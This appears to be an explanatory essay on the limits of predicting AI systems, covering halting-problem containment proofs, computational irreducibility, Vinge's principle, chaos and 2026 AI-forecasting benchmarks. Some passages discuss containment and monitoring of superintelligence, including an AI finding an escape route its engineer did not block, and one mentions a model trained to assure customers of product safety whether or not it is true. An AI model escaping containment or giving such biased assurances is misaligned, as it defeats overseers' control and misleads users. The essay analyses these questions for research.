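The title of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, is much stronger than the proof supports. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge objected that engineers care about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. People can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. The researchers added that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines.

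The first objection is not quite enough. A universal machine, which runs any program supplied to it as input, is itself one particular program, and no method can tell for every input whether it will halt. A coding agent that writes and runs its own programs comes close to being such a machine. The second objection is better, and developers can achieve much of what it requires without restricting what an agent writes, by cutting off every program after a fixed time. A simulation would then show whether the harmful command comes up before the cut-off. The simulation would also need every input the system will receive from the outside world, and nobody knows all of those in advance. But that is a practical difficulty, and it affects a simple thermostat as well as a superintelligence.

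The definition of containment also requires more than safety, because the control strategy has to let through everything harmless. The theorem does not rule out a cautious controller that blocks whatever it cannot prove safe, though such a controller would block some useful programs, perhaps most of them. Alfonseca and colleagues think that formal verification, which means proving that a program meets its specification, works only for programs far more restricted than a superintelligence would be. They may be right, but this is an engineering judgement that doesn't follow from the halting theorem. They also accept that approximate methods might bring the error rate arbitrarily close to zero, and that people sensibly use smartphones without any proof that an app won't start a nuclear war.

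The "busy beavers" that Alfonseca and colleagues use as a comparison show how much people can learn about single cases of an undecidable problem. A busy beaver is a Turing machine, a very simple model computer, that starts with a blank tape and, before halting, writes at least as many symbols as any other halting machine with the same number of internal states. No program can identify busy beavers for every number of states. When they wrote, even the five-state case was open, because about 40 machines seemed to run forever and nobody had proved that they did. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that the five-state busy beaver is a machine that Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found in 1989, which halts after 47,176,870 steps.

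### Processes without a shortcut

Even if a program is certain to finish, running it may be the quickest way to get its result. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, calls such processes computationally irreducible. He studied them in cellular automata, grids of cells that change colour step by step according to a fixed rule.

In one simple program, each cell in a row becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black on the previous step, and otherwise becomes white. A single black cell soon grows into an intricate pattern, but some later steps can be worked out without running the ones in between. Over two steps, a cell's original colour affects it twice, once through each neighbour, and the two effects cancel. So after two steps the cell is black if and only if exactly one of the cells two places away was black at the start. The same holds for 4 steps and cells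 4 places away, for 8 and 8, and for every further doubling. A cell's colour after 1,024 steps can therefore be found by looking at just two cells of the original row.

Wolfram conjectured that most systems have no such shortcut. It is hard to confirm that any particular system lacks one because, as *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) notes, there may be a shortcut that nobody knows. Someone who missed the cancellation could easily have thought the rule above was irreducible.

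Irreducibility is also harder to define than it looks. Zwirn and Delahaye call a process irreducible if every way of computing step n goes through *approximately* the same earlier steps. Requiring exactly the same steps would be too strict, because a program could go through slightly altered versions of them and convert the last one into the right answer, which would avoid the original steps without saving any work. Zwirn and Delahaye prove that, under their definition, nothing can reach step n faster than a simulation.

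Mathematicians have proved that there is no general shortcut for predicting what programs will output. Under the time hierarchy theorem, a program can solve some problems in about n² log² n steps that no program can solve in n² steps. Making a universal machine much faster would speed up every program it runs, including programs for those problems, so no such speedup is possible. Wolfram's claim that *most* individual processes lack a shortcut is much stronger and is still a conjecture.

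Forecasters can often get around irreducibility. Irreducibility means the steps can't be skipped, but a faster computer can still run them and get the result first. It also applies only to exact results. If the last line of a long program doubles a whole number and prints it, the output will be even, whatever the earlier lines did. Similarly, a language model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so there may be no way to find the 1,000th token of a reply without generating the first 999, but a forecaster who only wants to know whether the reply will be correct may not need the 1,000th token.

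### Predictors and choosers who defy them

Complexity is not the only thing that can defeat a prediction. The contrary machine in Rummens and Cuypers' example needs a program of only two lines:

> Read the forecast of this program's output.
> If the forecast is 0, print 1; otherwise print 0.

The program is trivial, halts at once and involves no chance, but no forecast that it reads can be right.

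Announcing a probability instead of a definite output doesn't help. Suppose the program reads the announced probability that it will print 1, and prints 1 only if that probability is below 50 per cent. If a forecaster announces 50 per cent, the program prints 0 and the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster announces 49 per cent, the program prints 1 and the score is 0.51 squared, or about 0.26. No announcement can score better than 0.25, which anyone can get on a coin toss by saying 50 per cent. A second forecast, hidden from the program, could still get a perfect score of 0.

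The physicist Donald MacKay discussed the human version in "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice", a 1960 article in *Mind*. He imagined an observer who knows the complete state of a woman's brain and correctly predicts what she will choose. Believing the prediction would change the state of her brain, so the prediction might no longer hold. The observer could allow for this and find a prediction that would come true if she believed it. But its truth would then depend on her believing it, so she would not be mistaken to disbelieve it. MacKay concluded that she isn't bound to accept any prediction of her choice until she has made up her mind, even if the observer can secretly predict it correctly.

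The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) that a prediction may fail even if the predictor keeps it secret. He imagined a chooser who cares more about surprising the predictor than about getting her best option instead of her worst. She knows all the information the predictor has about her, and has time to work out what it implies. If it implies that she will turn left, she can turn right, so the information cannot lead to a correct prediction. Foreseeing the switch and reversing the forecast would not help the predictor, because the chooser would work out the reversal too. Scriven noted that the chooser could be a computer, since the motive is simple to program.

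David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that Scriven had tacitly assumed that both sides can finish their calculations. Suppose, as an invented example, that predicting the other side takes twice as many steps as that side has available. If the chooser has 1,000 steps, a predictor with 2,000 can finish. To duplicate that prediction, the chooser would need 4,000 steps, but then the predictor would need 8,000, so no pair of numbers lets both finish.

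For any predictor there could be a chooser who escapes prediction, but that chooser could still be predicted by someone else. Scriven needed one chooser who could escape *every* predictor. A chooser with unlimited time could do this, but a predictor could then have unlimited time as well, and the two might calculate forever. Lewis and Richardson did not accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle. Their reply seems right, and it means that prediction is not impossible, as Scriven claimed, but depends on how much computing power each side has. A developer has the advantage if it can use far more computation to predict a model's reply than the model can use to produce it.

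In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), the physicist David Wolpert proved that two independent devices can't both infer each other, however much either can calculate. A device here is anything that people can set up in various ways and that ends with a yes or a no, such as a forecasting computer, a measuring instrument or a memory. One device infers another if, for each question about the other's answer, some set-up guarantees a correct reply. Two devices are independent if any set-up of one can occur together with any set-up of the other.

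A and B cannot each infer the other. If A can infer B, A has a set-up for the question "Will B say yes?" that makes A's answer always match B's. If B can infer A, B has a set-up for the question "Will A say no?" that makes B's answer always the opposite of A's. If both set-ups are used at once, the two answers have to be the same and different, which is impossible.

Wolpert's theorem holds under any laws of physics and for computers of any power. Similar reasoning shows that no device can infer itself, which is a cleaner version of Popper's claim about self-prediction. But device A can infer device B as long as B can't also infer A. So a monitoring program could in principle be certain of an AI system's answers, provided the system couldn't also be certain of the monitor's. Wolpert observes that such limits often don't matter, because people usually want to infer a particular thing rather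 than everything.

### When a published forecast can change a model

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that a reasoner who is part of the world must be smaller than the world, and so cannot hold a complete, detailed model of it. People who forecast AI are in this position, and their forecasts are also part of the world that produces the next AI model.

A forecast can affect a model's stored facts only if it appears before the developer collects the training text and gets through the developer's filters. A later forecast can reach the model only through a search or a user's prompt. A forecast that a 2030 model will date the obscure bridge to 1790 puts the bridge and the date on the same web page, which could help make the forecast come true even if the date is wrong. One page would rarely be enough, since the models that Gu and colleagues tested were much less accurate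 on answers found in only a few documents. Forecasts can also change models by influencing developers. If someone predicts that models will keep failing a certain kind of puzzle, developers may train the next model on such puzzles.

Forecasters can sometimes allow for their own influence. Suppose a candidate's supporters relax when they expect to win, so that the candidate's percentage of the vote is 66 minus one fifth of the published forecast. Publishing 60 would produce a result of 54, but publishing 55 would produce 55. According to Scriven, the economist Herbert Simon showed that forecasters can sometimes find such a number, but they have to know how people will respond, and the response has to be gradual. Scriven's counterexample is a candidate who loses a block of supporters as soon as a forecast shows him winning. He might get 48 per cent if the forecast puts him ahead and 52 per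 cent if it puts him behind, so no published forecast would predict the right winner.

*Fixed points and free will* makes the same point about choosers. Anyone who can always defy an announced probability must change their response abruptly at some probability, as the two-line program does at 50 per cent. Forecasters can't easily know in advance whether a model's response to a forecast will be gradual. A forecaster worried about this can instead publish just a cryptographic fingerprint of the forecast, a short code that doesn't reveal the text but lets anyone check the forecast against it once the text is released.

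### Probabilities for unfinished computations

People can often give sensible probabilities for a program's output without running it to the end, but ordinary probability theory does not explain how. The theory was made for empirical uncertainty, such as whether an unseen coin has landed heads, which thinking cannot resolve. Uncertainty about what a known program will output on a known input is logical, and thinking could resolve it. Forecasts about an existing model can involve mostly logical uncertainty, while forecasts about a model that nobody has built involve a great deal of both kinds.

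The difficulty comes from the rule that a statement can't be more probable than anything it implies. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, and in standard logic every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. The rule then requires anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 to be equally certain that the digit is a 7. A person who hasn't worked out the digit, and reasonably gives a 7 a probability of 10 per cent, breaks the rule.

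*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced this demand with a weaker one, framed in terms of an imaginary stock market. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10 per cent. Each day a slow process proves some more theorems, and traders buy and sell. A trader is any strategy that a program can carry out in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible profits are not. The weaker demand is that no trader can exploit the market, and prices that meet it form a *logical inductor*.

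If about a tenth of the statements "the nth digit of pi is a 7" are true for very large n, and no efficient program can predict which, the market's prices for distant digits have to approach 10 cents to avoid exploitation. If every share were priced at 30 cents, a trader who sold one share in each of 1,000 digits would take in $300 and later pay out about $100, making a profit of $200. The trader could keep doing this and make unlimited profits without ever risking more than a fixed sum plus earlier winnings. If the price were 2 cents, a trader could buy the 1,000 shares for $20 and collect about $100. Once the theorem-proving process reaches a digit, its price goes to $1 or $0. No computer will reach the digit whose position is a 1 followed by 100 zeros, so 10 per cent is as good a forecast as anyone is likely to have.

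Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that sets such prices. It simulates the traders, adding more each day, and limits how much each can lose. It then combines their orders and searches for prices at which the traders together could gain almost nothing, however the statements turn out. Such prices always exist because the rules require traders' orders to change gradually as prices change. As with the election forecast of 55, the algorithm finds numbers that still hold after everyone has reacted to them. It can even price a statement that is true if its price is low and false if its price is high, such as "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". Over time, the price of such statements gets closer and closer to 50 cents.

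The algorithm often finds patterns long before it could check the individual cases. For example, if a program only ever prints numbers in a certain range, the algorithm's probabilities come to reflect this before each run finishes.

The logical induction algorithm is far too slow to use. Each day it has to simulate a longer list of strategies, nearly all of them useless, and search through an enormous number of possible prices. Its guarantees also apply only in the long run, so the price of any particular statement could be badly wrong for longer than anyone could wait. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical", and three years later Demski and Garrabrant still listed logical uncertainty as an open problem. Forecasters who want a probability for a real model's next answer have to apply ordinary statistics to its earlier answers.

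## Forecasting a system that knows more than the forecaster

A system that is more capable than the person trying to predict it poses a different problem from the limits of computability theory, which apply to simple programs too. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, ran into this problem when he tried to write a story about a person with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. An author can't give a character a better plan than the author can think of, though the author can spend a month on an idea that the character has in a second.

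### Predicting a stronger player

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, applied Vinge's point to Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play at least as well by making those moves. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't have predicted all its moves. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, a website about AI and mathematics, states the general rule that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in any domain too complicated for perfect play.

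The argument rules out predicting *every* move, but some moves are easy to predict. If a king is in check and has only one legal escape, a beginner can predict what the world champion will do. A club player who could predict 38 of a champion's 40 moves in a game could still lose in the champion's place by getting the other two wrong, so even a very high success rate doesn't make the predictor as strong as the champion.

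The result a more capable system reaches may be easier to predict than the moves it makes. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a much weaker opponent, Mr. G. A spectator who can't foresee Kasparov's moves or the final position can still expect him to win. A draw or a win for Mr. G would refute that prediction. Vingean uncertainty is the term for being unsure of a more capable agent's moves but fairly sure of the result.

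A person can be surer of how a game will end than of the moves that lead there. Suppose a spectator at a chess game gives each of Deep Blue's 20 legal moves a 5 per cent probability. A second program picks one of the 20 at random. The spectator has the same expectations about each program's next move, but should expect Deep Blue to win and the random program to lose. This is because the spectator knows that Deep Blue's choice depends on which move is good, even without knowing which move that is. A strange move by Deep Blue therefore probably has an advantage that the spectator missed, while a strange move by the random program is probably a blunder.

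Predicting the result also requires knowing the goal. If a programming error had made Deep Blue prefer positions in which it was losing, it would have played towards defeat with the same skill. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal themselves, but developers of current AI systems rely on training to produce the behaviour they want. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of a robot trained to find a red square in a labyrinth. The robot may have learned to solve labyrinths or to prefer red ground, and if it prefers red ground, it will paint the floor once somebody gives it red paint. To find out which it learned, the developers have to predict what it will do in new situations, so Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call it circular to predict a system's behaviour from its goals.

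Developers can test what the robot does with paint before they release it, just as an employer learns what a new employee cares about from small jobs before assigning large ones. Predicting the robot's later behaviour from its goal is then not circular, because the evidence about the goal comes from earlier behaviour. The test results may not apply to very different situations, though, and a more capable system will probably encounter more of those.

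### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the chess argument into a short proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a superintelligence, even if they know its final goals:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Making the same decisions makes the person as smart as the superintelligence.
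4. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The proof depends on several premises that these steps leave out. The person in step 1 has to predict *all* the decisions, because someone who predicts only most of them may still be much less smart, like the club player who predicts 38 moves out of 40. Step 2 works only if the predictions arrive in time to be used.

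Step 3 assumes that the person makes the predictions without help. A beginner with a copy of Deep Blue can predict its moves perfectly without being any better at chess. Arbital's version of the principle excludes such help by adding the words "without machine aid". A reader there objected that a person could, in principle, work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper instead of a machine. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person who managed one a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its work. The proof therefore has to count speed as part of being smart.

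Step 4 compares overall intelligence, but the contradiction follows only if the superintelligence does better than the person in the domain being predicted. For example, a superintelligence and a child who knows the strategy play noughts and crosses equally well. Anyone can also predict that a superintelligence trying to answer correctly will name Paris as the capital of France.

With these premises added, the proof shows that no unaided person can predict, in time, every decision of a system that makes better decisions than any person. This result is true but fairly weak. Yampolskiy accepts that people may be able to predict such a system better than chance, yet he concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. That conclusion follows only if the decisions nobody can predict include dangerous ones. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves, but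 they could predict that it would never move a rook diagonally, because the program considered only legal moves. A complete list of permitted actions is much harder to write for a system that acts in the world, but the proof doesn't address that difficulty.

Yampolskiy also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the amount of surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between predictor and system. This rule fails in simple games, where a large difference produces no surprise, and in the many reported cases of weak AI programs doing things their makers never expected. A program that is less capable than a person overall can still surprise people because it searches through options they rarely consider.

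Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a different argument, about safety. Like Popper, they assume that no intelligent system can be certain of its own conclusions in advance. If there were a simple procedure for predicting whether a system would behave safely, a sufficiently intelligent system could run it on itself and learn some of its own conclusions in advance. They conclude that no such procedure can exist.

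A system can know that its decision will fall within a certain range without knowing the decision, so the conclusion doesn't follow. A judge may know that a sentence won't exceed the legal maximum before considering what it should be. The procedure might also need measurements of the system's internal workings that the system can't make. Wolpert's theorem allows such one-way prediction.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". Yampolskiy quotes two people who disagreed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought it fairly predictable that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that competing superintelligences would follow some of the rules of economics. He also thought the world would reflect the values of whoever built the first one. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested working out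 what the laws of physics rule out. Nielsen's approach is safer because the laws of physics hold whatever the system wants, while Bostrom's predictions depend on what it wants and on its makers' ability to give it their values.

### Options the forecaster cannot list

A forecaster who is unsure which of 20 chess moves a program will make can still list all 20. Outside games, an AI system may have options the forecaster has never thought of. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds or say precisely what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a beginner in its choice of moves, but not in its physical actions, because the beginner knows it won't reach out and knock over the pieces.

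In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent uses facts that the forecaster doesn't know, so the forecaster wouldn't recognise a winning strategy even after seeing it. The Arbital article gives the example of someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They could understand a plan to run cold river water over the walls, but a sketch of an air conditioner would look like nonsense to them because they don't know that a fluid absorbs heat as it evaporates and releases it as it condenses.

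An AI system that knows more than the forecaster may find methods the forecaster hasn't thought of. This possibility should raise estimates of what the system will achieve and lower confidence that it can be contained. Suppose a forecaster can think of three ways for the system to halve the cost of a battery, and believes there is a 30 per cent chance that at least one will work. The probability that the system will halve the cost should be above 30 per cent, because it may find a fourth way. Now suppose a security engineer can think of three ways for the system to break out of the computer it runs on, and has blocked all three. The probability that it can't get out should still be below 100 per cent, because it may find a way the engineer missed.

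How much probability to set aside for unlisted options depends on how well people understand the domain. Chemists can be confident that no system will turn lead into gold by mixing non-radioactive chemicals, because chemical reactions don't change one element into another. People understand human psychology far less well, and the tricks that work on it have often surprised them. There is also a historical reason to set aside a lot: nobody in the tenth century could have listed the options of the twentieth, and there is no particular reason to think that the present generation is the first to know all the scientific laws that matter.

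The apparent absence of aliens is weak evidence that no discovery will allow travel faster than light. If such travel were possible, civilisations from a much larger part of the universe could have reached the earth by now, and it would be harder to explain why nobody has seen one.

### Expecting an answer from a system one trusts

A forecaster who can't follow a system's reasoning may still predict its answer. If the system is reliable, that prediction commits the forecaster to a view on the question itself. Suppose that a system in 2040 will have examined rocks from Mars and will report whether the planet ever had life, and that it will be right 99 per cent of the time, whichever answer is true. If the forecaster's credence in past life is x, the probability that the system will answer "yes" is 0.99x + 0.01(1 − x). A forecaster who is 95 per cent sure of a "yes" must therefore be about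 96 per cent sure that Mars once had life, and one who is only 60 per cent sure of past life should put the chance of a "yes" at about 60 per cent too.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a general rule of this kind in "Belief and the Will" (1984). His reflection principle was about a person's own future opinions. On the supposition that she will later have a credence of 0.8 in a statement, a person should have a credence of 0.8 in it now. The same rule applies to any source that the forecaster trusts to know everything she knows and to weigh it well. Averaging over all the credences that the source might end up with, she gets:

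> credence today = the sum of each possible future credence × the probability that the source will end up with it

Suppose the forecaster's credence in past life on Mars is 0.9, and she expects the system to end up with a credence of either 0.99 or 0.05. If q is the probability she gives to 0.99, then 0.9 = 0.99q + 0.05(1 − q), so q = 0.85/0.94, or about 0.904. If she were 99 per cent sure the system would end up at 0.99, her expected future credence would be about 0.98, and she should raise her credence to that today.

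So she can know that the system will know far more than she does about life on Mars, even though she can't expect it to raise or lower her credence on average. She can also expect it to improve her forecast. With a credence of 0.9, her average Brier score is 0.09. If the system's credences are trustworthy, its average score will be about 0.0135, which is nearly seven times better.

The principle is consistent with the earlier multiplication example, in which a forecaster had a credence of 10 per cent that a faster method exists, but gave "yes" a probability of 69 per cent if AI settled the question by the end of 2026. The average has to include the case in which AI does not settle the question, which had a probability of 0.971. In that case the forecaster's credence would fall to about 0.082, because a failed search is slight evidence that no faster method exists. The average is 0.020 × 1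 + 0.009 × 0 + 0.971 × 0.082, or about 0.10, which equals the forecaster's original credence.

The principle fails if the forecaster expects the source to be biased. A company might train its model to assure customers that the company's products are safe. If the model will output a 0.99 probability of safety whether or not a product is safe, the output carries no information, and a customer whose credence that the product is safe is 0.9 should keep it there. If the bias is smaller and the customer knows its size, she can correct for it.

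Deferring to a future model also fails if evidence will be lost. Suppose someone has read in a county survey that an obscure bridge dates from 1790. If the survey then burns, a model in 2030 may reasonably spread its credence over fifty years and give 1790 only 2 per cent. The reader can predict this and should remain certain of 1790. Future systems will have more evidence than any person on most subjects, but not all, and people who know something that nobody wrote down should not defer to a model on that subject.

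### What no system will know

A forecaster can sometimes be confident that no system, however intelligent, will know something. This requires showing that the information will be unavailable to the system or will not exist, because a sufficiently intelligent system may work out what is only difficult.

Some systems are chaotic, which means that small errors in measuring them grow exponentially. If the error at the start is δ, then after a time t it is about δe^(λt), where λ is a growth rate that depends on the system. A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size that anyone can tolerate, Δ. Setting δe^(λt) equal to Δ, dividing both sides by δ and taking logarithms gives the horizon:

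> t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Measuring 1,000 times more precisely divides δ by 1,000, which adds (1/λ) ln 1,000, or about 6.9/λ, to the horizon, however precise the measurements were before. Suppose errors in some system grow tenfold each day, so that λ is about 2.3 per day. Someone who measures a position to the nearest millimetre and can tolerate an error of a kilometre can forecast for six days. Measuring to the nearest thousandth of a millimetre extends this to nine days, and measuring 1,000 times more precisely again extends it to twelve.

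In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use this result to argue that some forecasts would be poor even with unlimited intelligence. Better instruments improve forecasts only slowly, and quantum physics limits how precise measurements can be. Weather simulations currently become less accurate than historical averages after about 10 days. According to the Hindustan Times, weather forecasts become random after about 15 days.

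How much chaos limits a forecast depends on λ, the rate at which small errors grow. The orbits of the inner planets are also chaotic, but the astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated in 1989 that errors in them take about five million years to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7). Chaos therefore does not prevent astronomers from forecasting next century's eclipses.

Even after the horizon, people can often predict averages. In London in 2040, January will almost certainly be colder than July, though nobody can say whether it will rain on a given day. Heninger and Johnson warn that in some chaotic systems the averages also change unpredictably. They also allow that a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed. It might also act so that it doesn't need the prediction, for example by recommending a stadium with a roof when it can't predict the weather on the day of a football match.

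Lost records set another limit, as with the bridge whose only survey burned. But people can easily mistake a record they can't read for one that no longer exists. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 turned a library of scrolls at Herculaneum into lumps of charcoal that fall apart when unrolled. In 2023, contestants in a public competition read passages from an unopened scroll by using AI to detect traces of ink in X-ray scans. A forecaster who says that nobody will ever know something should therefore explain what destroyed every trace of it.

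Finally, some events appear to be truly random. An atom of carbon-11 has a 50 per cent chance of decaying in the next 20 minutes or so, and according to standard quantum mechanics nothing in the atom or around it determines whether it will. Some physicists favour interpretations in which the outcome is fixed in advance, but even in those nobody can know it beforehand. The best possible forecast is therefore 50 per cent. But for a billion such atoms, the proportion that decays is very predictable, since the number will usually be within about 30,000 of half a billion.

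The limit is much less clear for human affairs. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically. Whether this makes whole brains unpredictable is an open question, though they think it probably does for some important aspects of behaviour. People also react to forecasts and to one another. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* contrasts the weather, which doesn't change when someone carries an umbrella, with governments, which adjust to one another's moves.

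### How close AI forecasters are to a ceiling

AI systems now forecast elections, wars and prices, and their record can help researchers look for a limit on how accurately anyone can predict such events. The systems are usually compared with superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. If AI systems become much more accurate than superforecasters, then superforecasters were not close to that limit.

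In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They think that events such as elections contain a great deal of "irreducible error" and that trained people are already close to the limit this puts on accuracy. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes the prediction in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Astral Codex Ten.

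AI systems have since roughly caught up with superforecasters. ForecastBench is a benchmark of questions about the future, some drawn from data series such as share prices and others from prediction markets, where people bet on events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. This was slightly sooner than November 2026, the date the institute had earlier extrapolated.

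The website Metaculus runs a more direct contest, in which a team of its ten best human forecasters and a team of the ten best AI programs answer the same questions. The score is zero if they do equally well and negative if the programs do worse. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives all the results so far:

| Season | Score of the AI team against the human team |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
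| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest difference is far too small to show that either team is better, though four of the ten people beat every individual program. In July, forecasters in another contest, the Metaculus Cup, gave a 15 per cent chance that a program would win that summer. A program won on 5 September, and its developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours on it.

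Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim that AI programs match superforecasters on ForecastBench. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the human forecasts all date from July 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although superforecasters do better when they work in teams and update their forecasts. It also suspects that the programs copy the market prices that the benchmark gives them.

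Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested how much the forecasters on ForecastBench added to those prices. On a scale where a perfect score is 100 and always saying 50 per cent scores 50, copying the price would have scored about 71. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. The top AI system scored about 77 and the superforecasters about 76, but after allowing for the number of tests, Dominus could not show that either had beaten the price. This equally weakens the claim that AI systems have mastered this kind of judgement and the evidence for the superforecasters' skill. The Metaculus contest is better evidence of parity because its people and programs forecast at the same time.

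Parity with human forecasters doesn't by itself show whether there is a ceiling, because a program at that level could be about to stop improving or on its way to far greater accuracy. The AI team's gain between spring and summer 2026 was too small to be statistically significant, which is consistent with both possibilities.

In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Daniel Reeves says he expects AI to become only slightly better than people at forecasting, though he excludes a true superintelligence from this claim. He and his colleagues once compared prediction markets with very simple statistical models on American sports and film revenues, and the markets were only slightly more accurate. He concludes that most events people care about are about as hard to predict as next month's weather.

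Alexander replies in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sport is a poor guide, because leagues use drafts and salary caps to keep results uncertain. The markets in the sports study had a Brier score only 0.04 better than always guessing 50 per cent, while the best human forecasters on Metaculus questions are 0.13 better. He sees about a 70 per cent chance that AI will forecast far better than the best people.

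Saying 50 per cent every time scores 0.25, so the best people on Metaculus must score about 0.12, and the dispute is over how far anyone could lower that score. If every question were about an event with a true chance of 86 or 14 per cent, 0.12 would be the best possible score and they would already have reached it. If the answers mostly depend on facts that somebody could find or work out, the best possible score is much lower. Alexander's example is whether AI will take most jobs by 2050, which someone who fully understood both AI and economics might be able to answer with near certainty. Sports results and elections a year away are probably closer to what Reeves describes.

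AI forecasters still make mistakes that aren't due to chance. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, notes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that they can't read some web pages that people can, and sometimes apply probability incorrectly. A program that equals the best people despite such faults should get better when developers fix them. This seems to be a stronger reason than Alexander's comparison with sport to expect at least some further improvement, though it doesn't show how much. The profits some developers report are weaker evidence. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, but people rarely hear about the developers who lose money. A program can also make money by finding badly priced bets faster than people do, without being more accurate than the best of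 them.

Most of this evidence concerns questions that resolve within a few months. In a later Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander lists harder kinds of forecast. About a year before that post, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash. Nobody has had time to test AI forecasts over decades.

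Forecasts about science may be harder still. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, turned 4,760 scientific advances into questions and put them to six models. Given four options, the best model picked the method that would lead to an advance 79 per cent of the time. But every model was close to chance at predicting whether an advance would happen by a certain date, and all tended to predict that advances would come later than they did. This yes-or-no test is somewhat unfair because its questions describe very specific findings. A sensible forecaster who didn't know that the researchers had built the questions from papers that later appeared would say that almost any such finding is unlikely. The models were also older than the ones that have caught up with superforecasters.

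Superforecasters and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, that year. AI did solve one. Some experts regard such misses as a single error repeated across many related questions, and expect the forecasts to improve. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from how often something has happened before does not work in a field that changes this fast.

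## Forecasting which recorded facts a model will hold

A fact that someone has already recorded is much easier to forecast than a discovery, because the forecaster can look for the text from which a model would learn it. Forecasting whether a model will have stored such a fact takes four steps:

1. Estimate how many documents in the training data state the fact.
2. Estimate how distinctive it is, meaning how strongly the name in the question points to this answer and not to others.
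3. Estimate how many parameters the model will have.
4. Find out how often existing models recall facts with similar figures, and use that rate as the probability.

### Why repetition matters

During training, each document that gives the date of a bridge slightly adjusts the model's parameters, making the model more likely to produce that date. The adjustments for billions of other passages can undo the effect of one such document, but the combined effect of thousands usually lasts.

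Gu and colleagues measured the effect of repetition by searching the 97 million web documents that their models had learned from. For each test question, they retrieved the 100 documents that matched it best, kept those containing the answer, and used another language model to remove any that contained it by coincidence, such as a page about a song called "Paris" when the question was about the city. They found a supporting document for 66 per cent of the questions that people had typed into Google. On the rest, a model with 1.9 billion parameters, answering from memory, gave exactly the right answer only 0.8 per cent of the time. So the safest forecast is that a small model will almost never state a fact that its training text doesn't contain.

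Repetition made the larger models more accurate, but not the smallest, which had 561 million parameters. Gu and colleagues suggest that this model was too small to memorise the facts. But it got only 2 or 3 per cent of answers exactly right even when given a passage that contained the answers, so it may just have been bad at answering questions.

Facts that appear on many pages may also be easier for models for other reasons, such as being easy to guess. *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments that avoid this problem, in which researchers invented biographies and controlled how often a model saw each fact. Models that saw each fact 1,000 times stored about twice as much information per parameter as models that saw it 100 times.

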